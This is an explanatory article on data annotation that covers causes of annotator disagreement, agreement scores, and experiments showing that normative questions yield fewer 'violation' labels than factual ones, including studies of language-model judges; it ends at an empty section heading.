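# Effects of task context and unsure options on annotator labels and disagreement

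## How labels are made and why annotators disagree

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements to raw material so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. A label may record whether a photo shows a bicycle, whether a post is hateful, or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Annotators often disagree. Their labels depend partly on the design of the task, including the wording of the question, what annotators know about how their answers will be used, and whether they can say they are unsure. For years, however, developers attributed most disagreement to poor work and removed it by taking a vote.

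### The parts of a labelling task

An annotator, usually a person but sometimes a language model, assigns labels to items such as texts, images or AI answers. The instructions are everything the annotator is told about how to label, including definitions and examples, and the label set is the list of answers they can choose from. Several annotators normally label each item. Aggregation combines their answers into one label, most often by majority vote. A soft label instead keeps the distribution of answers. For example, if two out of three annotators choose "sexist", the soft label is two-thirds sexist.

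*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes the labelling of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The instructions defined sexism and described eight types of it and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. A majority vote hides this disagreement because a comment gets the same label whether two or all three annotators chose it.

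A constructed example is easier to vary. Suppose an online forum has a rule, "Do not insult other members", and its moderators want software that spots violations. They hire three annotators to label old comments as "insult", "criticism" or "neither". The instructions quote the rule and add that an insult attacks a member, while criticism attacks what a member wrote or did. The majority label wins. (If all three annotators choose differently, there is no majority to take.)

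### From question to label

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that labelling resembles answering a questionnaire. The standard account of how people do that, from survey research, has four steps. Respondents understand the question and the answer options (comprehension), search memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine what they find into a judgement (integration), and match that judgement to one of the options (mapping).

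Suppose an annotator must decide whether to label this forum comment an insult: "Nice work, genius. The link in your guide has been dead since March." At comprehension, the annotator decides whether "insult" covers sarcasm. A context statement, meaning anything the annotator is told about the setting, use or consequences of the labels, can affect this decision. An annotator who knows that the forum serves schoolchildren learning to program may read the rule more broadly than one who pictures a board for professionals. At retrieval, the annotator recalls the definitions and perhaps a much nastier comment from a minute ago. At integration, the annotator weighs "genius" against a correct and useful report of a broken link. Context can also affect this step, since the annotator may be more lenient if an "insult" label suspends the commenter for a week.

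Suppose the annotator concludes that the comment both mocks the member and criticises the guide. When mapping this judgement to a label, they can record only one of the two. Adding a fourth label, "both", would change what they record without changing their judgement.

Annotators don't always follow these steps in order. Reading the options can lead them to reconsider the question, so an annotator who sees "criticism" on the list may interpret "insult" more narrowly.

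All this applies a theory about surveys to labels, and Eckman and colleagues present many of its consequences for labelling as hypotheses. Kern and colleagues tested one of these directly, in an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe. They randomly assigned annotators to different versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language in tweets. One version put both questions on a single screen, and another, otherwise the same, put each on its own screen. Annotators applied both labels more often when the questions were on separate screens.

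People also cut the process short. Survey researchers call it satisficing when a respondent gives an acceptable answer with little effort, for instance by taking the first option that seems roughly right. Respondents tend to skip instructions and leave definitions unopened, especially when they believe they already know what a word means, as with "insult".

### Five sources of disagreement

Two annotators can part ways for quite different reasons. On the forum:

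- Slip: a tired annotator clicks "neither" on "You are an idiot."
- Ambiguous item: "Classic Dave" may be a jibe or a compliment, and nothing in the comment settles which.
- Unclear instruction: "The moderators here are clowns" attacks people, but the rule protects "other members" and leaves open whether moderators count.
- Missing category: "You're an idiot, and step two of your guide deletes people's files" is an insult and a criticism, and the label set has no answer for both.
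- Differing values: two annotators read "You clearly haven't thought about this" in the same way, and only one of them considers such bluntness insulting.

Here, an instruction is unclear if two careful annotators can reasonably read it differently. A category is missing if some kind of item fits none of the available labels.

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently, and they differ most over the word "ambiguity". *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates an ambiguous task from an ambiguous input. The task is ambiguous in "Berlin decided ...", where annotators may tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation until the guidelines specify how to label a city name that stands for a government. A post with a reclaimed slur is an ambiguous input, because judging it requires knowing who wrote it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*,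 reserve "ambiguity" for instructions that do not settle the answer, and use "impossibility" when the item itself holds too little information. They make this distinction because vague instructions need to be rewritten, and retraining or dismissing annotators will not fix them. They cite research on annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers.

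The border is blurry. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between items and guidelines, and the clowns comment supports this view, since one more sentence in the rule would make it easy to label. "Classic Dave" is harder to resolve. The forum could tell annotators what to do with comments they cannot interpret, but they still would not know what the author meant.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put several of these sources into one statistical model. In it, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on:

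- μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, the shared reading of the item plus this annotator's own stable departure from it;
- βⱼ, how hard the item is for everybody;
- ρᵢ, the annotator's general tendencies, such as missing subtle sarcasm;
- σᵢⱼₜ, the slip of the moment.

Chew and colleagues fitted simpler versions of the model to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and had later reviewed their own and one another's answers. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, items accounted for most of the variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74 against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for labelling rounds. When only answers that the annotator later rejected counted, the standard deviation was 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Four people are too few to estimate that last figure precisely, but whether items or annotators accounted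 for more of the variation still depended on the definition of an error.

The model has no term for the instructions or the label set. All four annotators worked from the same ones, so the effect of a vague rule would look like item difficulty or one annotator's personal interpretation. A split-sample test measures that effect directly by randomly assigning annotators to two versions of a task and comparing their labels.

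### What an agreement score measures

Most projects sum up disagreement in a single number. Suppose two of the forum's annotators both judge whether each of 100 comments is an insult.

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Annotator A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 20 + 60 comments, so percent agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each annotator says yes to 30 comments in 100, so if they answered independently at those rates, both would say yes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would say no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually fill:

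κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

The value 0.52 doesn't show which of the five sources caused the disagreement. The 20 split comments might all result from slips, or they might all mention moderators. Bazaid and Zubiaga report almost the same value, 0.532, on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators, but they also had other evidence. Their annotators labeled between 95.3% and 100% of hidden test comments correctly and, on average, gave the same answer as before to 93.4% of repeated ones, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Yet one of the three Moroccan annotators called 33.2% of the comments sexist, while another called 55.3% of the same comments sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators had different thresholds for calling a comment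 sexist. They add that the test comments were clear cases, so they didn't cover the borderline cases where such a difference would arise.

A very low kappa can be just as misleading. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators to characterise what Reddit comments imply. On the English comments, kappa for the type of claim was 0.06. The annotators then reviewed 47 comments to work out why they had differed. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of those comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers as agreement when they accepted each other's as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. The sample is small, and people may be generous when reviewing their own disagreements, but the near-zero kappa clearly did not mean that the labels were worthless.

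High agreement can also be misleading. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can share a misreading and therefore agree on the wrong answer. Identifying the causes of agreement or disagreement requires evidence beyond the score, such as repeated items or annotators' comments.

### Surveying beliefs or applying a standard

Whether disagreement between annotators is a problem depends on the purpose of the labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what annotators believe and encourages them to use their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. Under a prescriptive design, each disagreement is a "call to action", because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.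 Under a descriptive design, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to learn about.

They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had a link to detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but got only a short definition.

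| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about "criteria" evidently had little effect by itself, since the control group agreed no more than people who were giving their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues credit the detailed guidelines for the prescriptive group's higher agreement. Only that group was also asked to set personal feelings aside, but a gap of 0.63 seems too large for one sentence to explain. Enough of these annotators must have followed the link to the guidelines to affect agreement, although survey respondents may leave definitions unopened. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators split two to one, so an ordinary sample would probably yield more agreement in every group.

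The forum has a written rule to enforce, so its task is prescriptive. Disagreement over the clowns comment is therefore a fault in the instructions, and someone has to decide whether moderators count as members. If the forum instead wanted to learn what its members find insulting, the task would be descriptive. Disagreement over "You clearly haven't thought about this" would then be part of what it wanted to learn, and a majority vote would discard it. Careless mistakes are a problem in both designs, but Röttger and colleagues concede that they are harder to catch in the descriptive one because there is no written standard to check answers against.

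Many projects never choose between the two approaches. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and found that two fit neither approach clearly and several others leaned only moderately toward one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) add in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that many tasks sensibly mix the two. For example, annotators may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and the task designer has to specify which labels are acceptable.

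Fleisig and colleagues describe a wider change in how researchers view disagreement. Researchers used to treat it as noise from biased or inept annotators and expected it mainly in "subjective" tasks, though people also disagree in image classification, for example over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. More recently, "perspectivist" researchers have treated this variation as information and often look for its causes in annotators' demographics, which Fleisig and colleagues consider only part of the explanation.

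What annotators know about the task also affects their labels. Fleisig and colleagues observe that designers rarely tell annotators much about a task's context. Yet context changes the answers. People who judge whether an item breaks a rule say yes less often than people who judge whether the features named in the rule are present. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk and found that nearly half wanted more information about how others would use their annotations. Without it, they have to guess. One annotator labeling forum comments may assume that the author of a flagged comment will get a polite reminder, while another assumes a permanent ban. If they then disagree about "Nice work, genius", the disagreement will look like a difference in values, although it began with information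 missing from the instructions.

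## Asking whether a fact holds or whether a rule is broken

The forum's moderators could ask annotators a factual question, about whether a feature is present in the item ("Does this comment mock a member?"), and have software count every yes as a violation. Or they could ask a normative question, about whether the item breaks a rule ("Does this comment break the rule against insulting other members?"). If the rule defines an insult as mockery and nothing else, both questions should produce the same labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 8,000 images and texts and found that people were less willing to declare a violation than to report the features that constitute one.

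### Four rules and two ways of asking

The researchers wrote four fictional rules after looking at real dress codes, school meal policies, building pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule names three features, and any one of them is enough for a violation.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these |
|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
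| Meal (school canteen) | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet (dogs in a block of flats) | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment (online forum) | negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; a threat; obscene language |

The researchers avoided features that depend on someone's intentions or on expert knowledge, such as "sexually provocative" clothes or allergens in food. They kept vague words like "large" and "short", which people can reasonably interpret differently.

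Each setting had 2,000 items from existing datasets. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases are probably more common than in an ordinary sample. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk labelled every item in each condition.

In the factual condition, annotators answered yes or no for each of the three features and never saw the rule. The researchers worked out the verdict afterwards. If an annotator reported at least one feature, that annotator's label for the item became "violation". In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, answered whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. (The paper calls the factual condition "descriptive", which has nothing to do with Röttger and colleagues' use of that word for surveying annotators' own beliefs.)

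Suppose a photo shows a plate of chips with a small salad. If an annotator in the factual condition thinks the meal contains "a significant amount of fried food", that answer marks it as breaking the rule, though the annotator doesn't know this. An annotator in the normative condition looking at the same photo must decide whether the school should refuse to serve the meal.

The experiment was close to a split-sample test. Nobody could take part in two conditions of the same setting, but the researchers released the conditions in batches, one after another, instead of randomly assigning each person to one. Each person also labelled many items (about 150 in the normative meal group, where 262 people gave 40,000 labels), so a few unusually lenient people could have shifted an average. This is unlikely to have happened in the same direction in four separate settings, and the difference remained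 when the researchers controlled for age and gender among the annotators who had reported them.

### How far the labels moved

For each item, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the share of annotators in each condition whose answers amounted to "violation". On average, the shares differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets.

These averages ignore the direction of each gap, and chance alone produces such gaps. If half of all annotators would call an item a violation, two groups of 20 drawn from them will differ by about 13 points on average, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence by itself. Averages that keep the direction are more informative because chance gaps in opposite directions cancel out. By that measure, the factual answers yielded more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20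 points for meals and pets.

A gap of 15 points can easily change a majority label. If 60% of annotators report that a meal has a forbidden feature but only 45% say it breaks the rule, a model trained on the factual labels will learn to ban the meal, while one trained on the normative labels will learn to allow it.

Part of such a gap could come from how violations are counted. An annotator in the factual condition answers three questions, and a single yes is enough for a violation. If people click "yes" by mistake 5% of the time, they will give at least one mistaken yes across three questions in 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of cases, against 5% for one question about the rule. But annotators in the normative condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features as present less often than annotators in the factual condition did. Both groups answered yes or no for each feature, so mistaken clicks can't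 explain that difference.

The conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments, with clothing and pets in between. At the threshold the researchers used, a test can flag up to 5% of items when nothing differs, so chance alone could produce the figure for comments. The evidence for a difference on comments comes instead from the average over all 2,000. The figure for meals is probably too low, because a test with 20 answers per condition detects only large differences.

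One would expect the wording to matter most for borderline items, since a clear case such as a suit jacket with full-length trousers breaks no dress code however the question is put. Balagopalan and colleagues counted an item as contested if it drew at least 20% disagreement in the factual condition. The two conditions differed significantly on 63% of contested meals. Comments did not follow this pattern, as the conditions differed on 4.9% of uncontested comments but only 3.5% of comments overall.

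The setting most like the forum's showed the same tendency as the others, but weakly. The comments annotators disagreed on were not the ones most affected.

### What the models learned

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for text. They checked the models' predictions against normative labels for unseen items. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and had a higher false-positive rate in all four settings, meaning they more often predicted a violation where people had found none.

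In the researchers' tests, switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the normative labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the normative training data. On comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT while keeping the factual labels improved accuracy by 2.1%, whereas keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. These two figures are rough because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and even the ranking of the two models changed.

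"Accuracy" and "false positive" here treat the normative labels as correct. Someone who only wanted to know which photos show fried food would grade the models differently. The experiment measures the error introduced by using factual labels to predict people's verdicts. ResNet-50 and ALBERT are tiny by current standards, but a stronger model trained on the same factual labels would not remove that error, because it would learn the excess violations in those labels more faithfully.

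### Telling annotators the setting

The normative group may have been more lenient only because it knew the context. A dress that shows a lot of skin for an office may show very little for a party, and only the normative annotators knew that they were judging clothes for an office. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that added a sentence of context to the same factual questions. They told these annotators that the features would help evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", or whether comments were "respectful".

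Factual labels with context still differed significantly from normative labels on average, and did so on as many as half of the contested items. For meals (P = 0.22) and pets (P = 0.08), they did not differ significantly from factual labels without context. That doesn't prove that context had no effect in those settings, and 0.08 is not far from the usual cut-off of 0.05. But meals and pets had the largest gaps between factual and normative labels without context, at 15 to 20 points. If missing context had been the main cause, the extra sentence should have closed most of that gap, and a shift of that size would have been hard to miss with 2,000 items.

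For comments, the sentence seems to have made factual and normative labels differ more often. The share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Reading the word "respectful" may have led annotators to notice more disrespect, though the researchers did not test this.

Annotators in the normative condition knew more about how others would use their labels, but they also read the exact rule, gave a verdict and had to justify it. Any of these could have made them more lenient, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the use. People often cite the study as evidence that annotators label differently when they have this knowledge. The senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, described it in much this way in *Study*, an article by MIT News, saying that people would label features differently "if they knew those features would be used for a judgment".

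A test of knowledge alone would keep the factual question and change only what annotators know about how their answers will be used. The study's third condition comes closest to this. Annotators were told a purpose for the features, but not the rule, that a single yes would count as a violation, or that anyone would face consequences. This partial disclosure closed little or none of the gap. The study therefore shows that people report fewer violations when asked for a verdict under a stated rule than when asked about the rule's features, and that naming the setting and a general aim does not remove the difference. It does not show whether a fuller statement of use would change the factual answers, or what effect knowing that the labels will train an AI would have.

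The missing comparison would be easy to run on the forum. Two groups would answer "Does this comment mock a member?", but only one would first read that each yes answer suspends the commenter for a week.

### Why a violation takes more certainty

Balagopalan and colleagues checked two simpler explanations on subsamples of their data. The first was the wording of the verdict, since people often choose differently when the same option is presented as a gain or as a loss. But annotators who judged whether an item complied with the rule gave much the same verdicts as those who judged whether it violated the rule. The second was the order of the questions. In an older experiment that the researchers cite, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. In the subsample, giving the verdict before or after marking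 the features made no significant difference. Subsamples can miss small effects, but neither wording nor order seems able to produce a gap of 15 or 20 points.

The researchers suggest that the two kinds of mistake feel different, because wrongly reporting a short skirt misdescribes a photo, while wrongly reporting a violation may harm a person. Annotators may therefore give the item the benefit of the doubt when asked about a rule.

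A short calculation makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability, in the annotator's own estimation, that the item really is a violation. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a wrong accusation, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here a missed violation. Correct answers cost nothing. Then:

- saying "violation" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the accusation is wrong with probability 1 − *p*;
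- saying "no violation" has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN.

An annotator who wants to keep the expected cost low should say "violation" only when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is smaller than *p* × C_FN. Rearranging gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the annotator picks the more likely answer. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

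Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that "Nice work, genius" counts as mockery. Asked whether it mocks a member, with nothing at stake, the annotator says yes. Asked whether it breaks the rule, and picturing a suspended member, the same annotator says no without having changed their mind about the comment. Likewise, an annotator who imagines a polite reminder may use a threshold near 0.5, and one who imagines a permanent ban may use 0.9. (An unsure option would add a third possible answer and change the sums.)

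Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Only items with *p* between the two thresholds should change labels, which would explain why labels changed so much for contested meals and generally less for obvious cases. Replacing "violation" with "compliance" doesn't change how bad each kind of error would be, so it should have no effect, and none appeared. The statement that a dog would live in a small space doesn't mention anyone losing a pet, so giving it to annotators shouldn't close the gap either. The weak result for contested comments fits less well.

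But the researchers did not ask annotators how bad they thought each mistake was, or vary the penalty for breaking a rule. The rules were fictional, so the labels could not harm any real dog owner or diner. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team did not explicitly test why the difference arises. The threshold is therefore a way of stating one explanation clearly, and the label percentages can't be used to infer how harmful annotators thought an accusation would be.

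One serious rival explanation is that people who apply a rule often consider its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people short stories about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, whose stated purpose was to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. In some versions, someone brings an unruly dog. In others, a blind customer brings a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, or a customer brings a badly behaved monkey, which breaks the purpose but not the text. Both text and purpose affected how strongly people agreed that the person "broke the rule".

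On this account, the normative annotators saw the forbidden feature but concluded that it did not cause the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent, so their labels did not reflect caution. For example, two old friends on the forum who call each other "you muppet" are using an insulting word, but a sensible moderator might still find no violation.

The answers about single features help a little in choosing between these explanations. An annotator who reasons from the rule's purpose can mark a placid Great Dane as "large" and still deny that it breaks the rule, so this reasoning need not reduce how often features are reported. Annotators in the normative condition did report the features less often, which fits reluctance to accuse somewhat better. This evidence is inconclusive, because these annotators marked features as reasons for their verdict, and someone who has just answered "no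 violation" may see no point in listing reasons for a violation. An experiment that varied the penalty while keeping the rule and its purpose fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

### When the annotator is a language model

The researchers planned to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. As of December 2026, no direct replication seems to have appeared, with experts or anyone else. The closest follow-up studies are about language models, which now do a lot of labelling, and their results are mixed.

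Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, put a factual and a normative question to three models about 928 videos from home security cameras. Human annotators had identified a theft or attempted break-in in 39.4% of the videos. Asked "Is there a crime happening?", Gemini 1.0 never answered yes, GPT-4 did so in 0.5% of its responses and Claude 3 Sonnet in about 12%. Asked "Should the police be called?", GPT-4 answered yes in 20% and the other two in about 45%. (The figures for GPT-4 leave out its many refusals.)

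The models said yes far more often to the normative question, the opposite of what people did in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. However, a meal breaks the school's rule only if it has one of the listed features, whereas a person may sensibly call the police on a mere suspicion. If missing a burglary is three times as bad as a needless call, the threshold for calling falls to a probability of 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. One of GPT-4's answers recommended calling because it was "better to be cautious". Normative questions don't inherently make annotators lenient, and their effect depends largely on which mistake seems worse. All three models are also long out of date.

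A closer parallel is *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models that assess the output of other AI systems. Six of these judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assessed 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. One version of the task gave the judge a single rule per request and counted any violation as a violation of the whole set. The other gave the judge all the rules together and required one verdict on the set.

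The two procedures gave different results for roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, depending on the model, and for 40% to 80% when there were all 57 rules. The judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the whole set. In one conversation, an AI assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw that rule among the others.

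As with the three features, part of the gap could arise because 57 separate requests give 57 chances of a stray yes. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule and found that 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, received significantly different verdicts in the two versions. When a judge had to list its verdict on every rule before judging the set, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list. The judge therefore became more lenient when it assessed each rule alongside the others, not when it combined the results.

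Every question in this study was normative, so it doesn't compare factual questions with questions about rules. It does show that a procedure of the same form, in which software combines narrow answers and treats any yes as a violation, can also be harsher than a direct verdict when the annotator is a machine. Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one in a single response reduced the conflict for three models and increased it for two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained one judge to make its verdicts on the whole set match its verdicts on single rules, and the conflict rate fell from 71% to 38%. They say that training in the other direction would be equally valid, and that developers should make the choice openly.

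Language models may not share people's restraint. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how people and models expect others to react to someone who breaks a social norm. People mostly favoured doing nothing, while the models expected more punishment and more intervention. Predicting reactions differs from labelling, so this only hints that models may also be quicker to find violations. Models do resemble people in weighing a rule's purpose. In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, all four models responded to both text and purpose, including in stories written after the models' training data ended. The answers of two models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, varied only about half as much as those of the human participants. A forum that used many runs of one such model in place of several people would see less disagreement, even on comments that divide its members.

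### Choosing the question

Which labels are right depends on what the software is for. If the forum wants to predict what its moderators would decide, normative labels measure that directly and factual labels are a proxy. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a well-known case in which a US health care algorithm used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the system had spent less on them. Calling every mocking comment a violation also uses a proxy, the factual label, in place of the judgment the forum wants to predict, though this is a milder case.

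If the forum wants to know how much mockery its members put up with, factual labels are the right ones. They also remain usable when the rules change. If the moderators decide to tolerate obscenity, the software can recompute violations from the existing labels for mockery, threats and obscenity, whereas verdicts made under the old rule become obsolete. Factual labels also give a member whose comment is removed a specific reason to dispute.

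Recomputing works only if annotators have recorded every fact that the rule depends on. That was easy with Balagopalan and colleagues' rules, where any one of three features is enough for a violation. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) analyses content policies like those platforms use, in which one clause may override another, apply only once some condition holds, or shift the point at which another takes effect. If a forum bans insults but allows friends to tease each other, annotators must label friendship as well as insults. The more exceptions a rule has, the more a computation from a few features will overstate the violations that moderators would punish.

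The strongest argument for factual labels is that direct verdicts may be prejudiced. Moderators might be stricter with newcomers, or with members who write in dialect, and a model trained on their verdicts would copy this. Asking only for facts seems less likely to produce prejudiced labels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, acknowledges that factual data are often easy to obtain and seem objective.

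Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice does not appear to explain their results, since the largest gaps were for meals and dogs, where there is little risk of prejudice. They add that facts can also reflect prejudice. COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, relies on records of rearrest, which depend on whom the police choose to arrest as well as who commits crimes. They would instead collect verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias, though they concede that this costs much more.

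The point about meals and dogs is sound, but it concerns the cause of the gap and doesn't show that verdicts on people are fair. Annotators can be lenient on average and still harsh towards some people. The COMPAS example is a better answer because it removes the presumption that facts are the safe choice. The proposed remedy is plausible but untested, since the experiment had no condition designed to reduce bias. A forum with good reason to distrust the verdicts could reasonably prefer factual labels, provided it checks how many more violations they produce.

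The forum can make that check with little effort. Balagopalan and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model to judge violations to test it on normative labels from the setting where it will operate, whatever labels it was trained on. They also ask those who publish datasets to disclose the exact question annotators answered, since a column headed "insult" doesn't show whether the question was about a fact or a broken rule. The forum could also ask annotators for a verdict and the grounds for it on the same screen, an option suggested by the paper's normative condition. This takes annotators longer, and the grounds can't replace independent factual labels, because people report fewer features when a verdict depends on them. But if two annotators disagree about "Nice work, genius", the moderators can see whether one missed the sarcasm or whether both noticed it and only one thought it broke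 the rule.

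## Telling annotators what their labels will be used for

Whatever question the forum asks, its annotators will form some idea of where their answers go. A context statement can replace their guesses with information of three kinds, which requesters often mix together:

- An AI will learn from the labels: "Your answers will train software that flags comments."
- The labels will affect certain people: "The forum suspends members whose comments the software flags."
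- The work matters: "Insults drive newcomers away, and you can help us stop them."

These could change the labels for different reasons. An annotator who hears about the software may try to teach it their own standards. One who thinks about a member being suspended may want to be surer before answering "insult", as the cost threshold suggests. One who hears that the work matters may take more care, but may also infer from the sentence about newcomers that the forum hopes for many "insult" labels. Balagopalan and colleagues' sentence of context mentioned neither an AI nor a penalty, so evidence on both has to come from elsewhere.

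### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answers

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them.

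In their first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The group told about training rejected more of the unfair offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), but responded to offers of $4 to $6 much as the other group did (p = 0.58). The difference between these two effects was significant (interaction p = 0.003).

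Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more to lose.

The two groups differed in what they saw as well as what they knew. On every round, people in the training group saw a picture of a webcam, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. The picture may have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may act more on principle. A sentence in the instructions that annotators read once and half forget could have a weaker effect.

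*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift across five studies. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept their changed behaviour. The researchers call this a habit, although a wish to stay consistent with earlier choices would produce the same behaviour. Either way, a project comparing labels made with and without a message about training should use different annotators for each, because the effect of the message may carry over into the next task.

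The participants' motives are less clear. WashU's own report, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, notes that the researchers did not ask about them. Kool suggested there that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three further experiments by reversing the AI's role. The AI would now learn to respond to offers, and for some participants these would be their own offers in a later session. Accepting low offers paid more immediately and would train the AI to accept low offers from these participants later, letting them keep more money. Participants seeking the most money should therefore have accepted every offer, but participants still rejected unfair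 ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that participants relied on intuition rather than deliberation. The result is evidence against careful pursuit of profit, but participants who thought hard and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected unfair offers.

All of these are choices with money at stake, not labels. A responder who turns down $2 is not describing the offer or applying a rule to it, and no response is incorrect. The motive plausibly carries over to labeling, since people who expect an AI to copy them may answer as they want the AI to behave. The size of the effect does not carry over, and it is hard to guess whether labels would shift more or less than choices in the game. An annotator usually loses no money by changing a label, which makes steering the AI easier than in the game. But a question like "Does this comment mock a member?" leaves less room for steering than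 a free choice about which offers to take.

No experiment published by December 2026 seems to have varied only the stated use of the labels and then compared the labels. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) comes close. Participants gave feedback on a system's errors with images. The researchers told some of them that the system would use their feedback to update itself, and told others that the feedback would only be saved for quality control. Everything else about how people used the system stayed the same. But the main outcomes were participants' trust in the system and their impression of its accuracy, and the researchers checked the correctness of the feedback only to ensure its quality.

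### Knowing how the AI will interpret an answer

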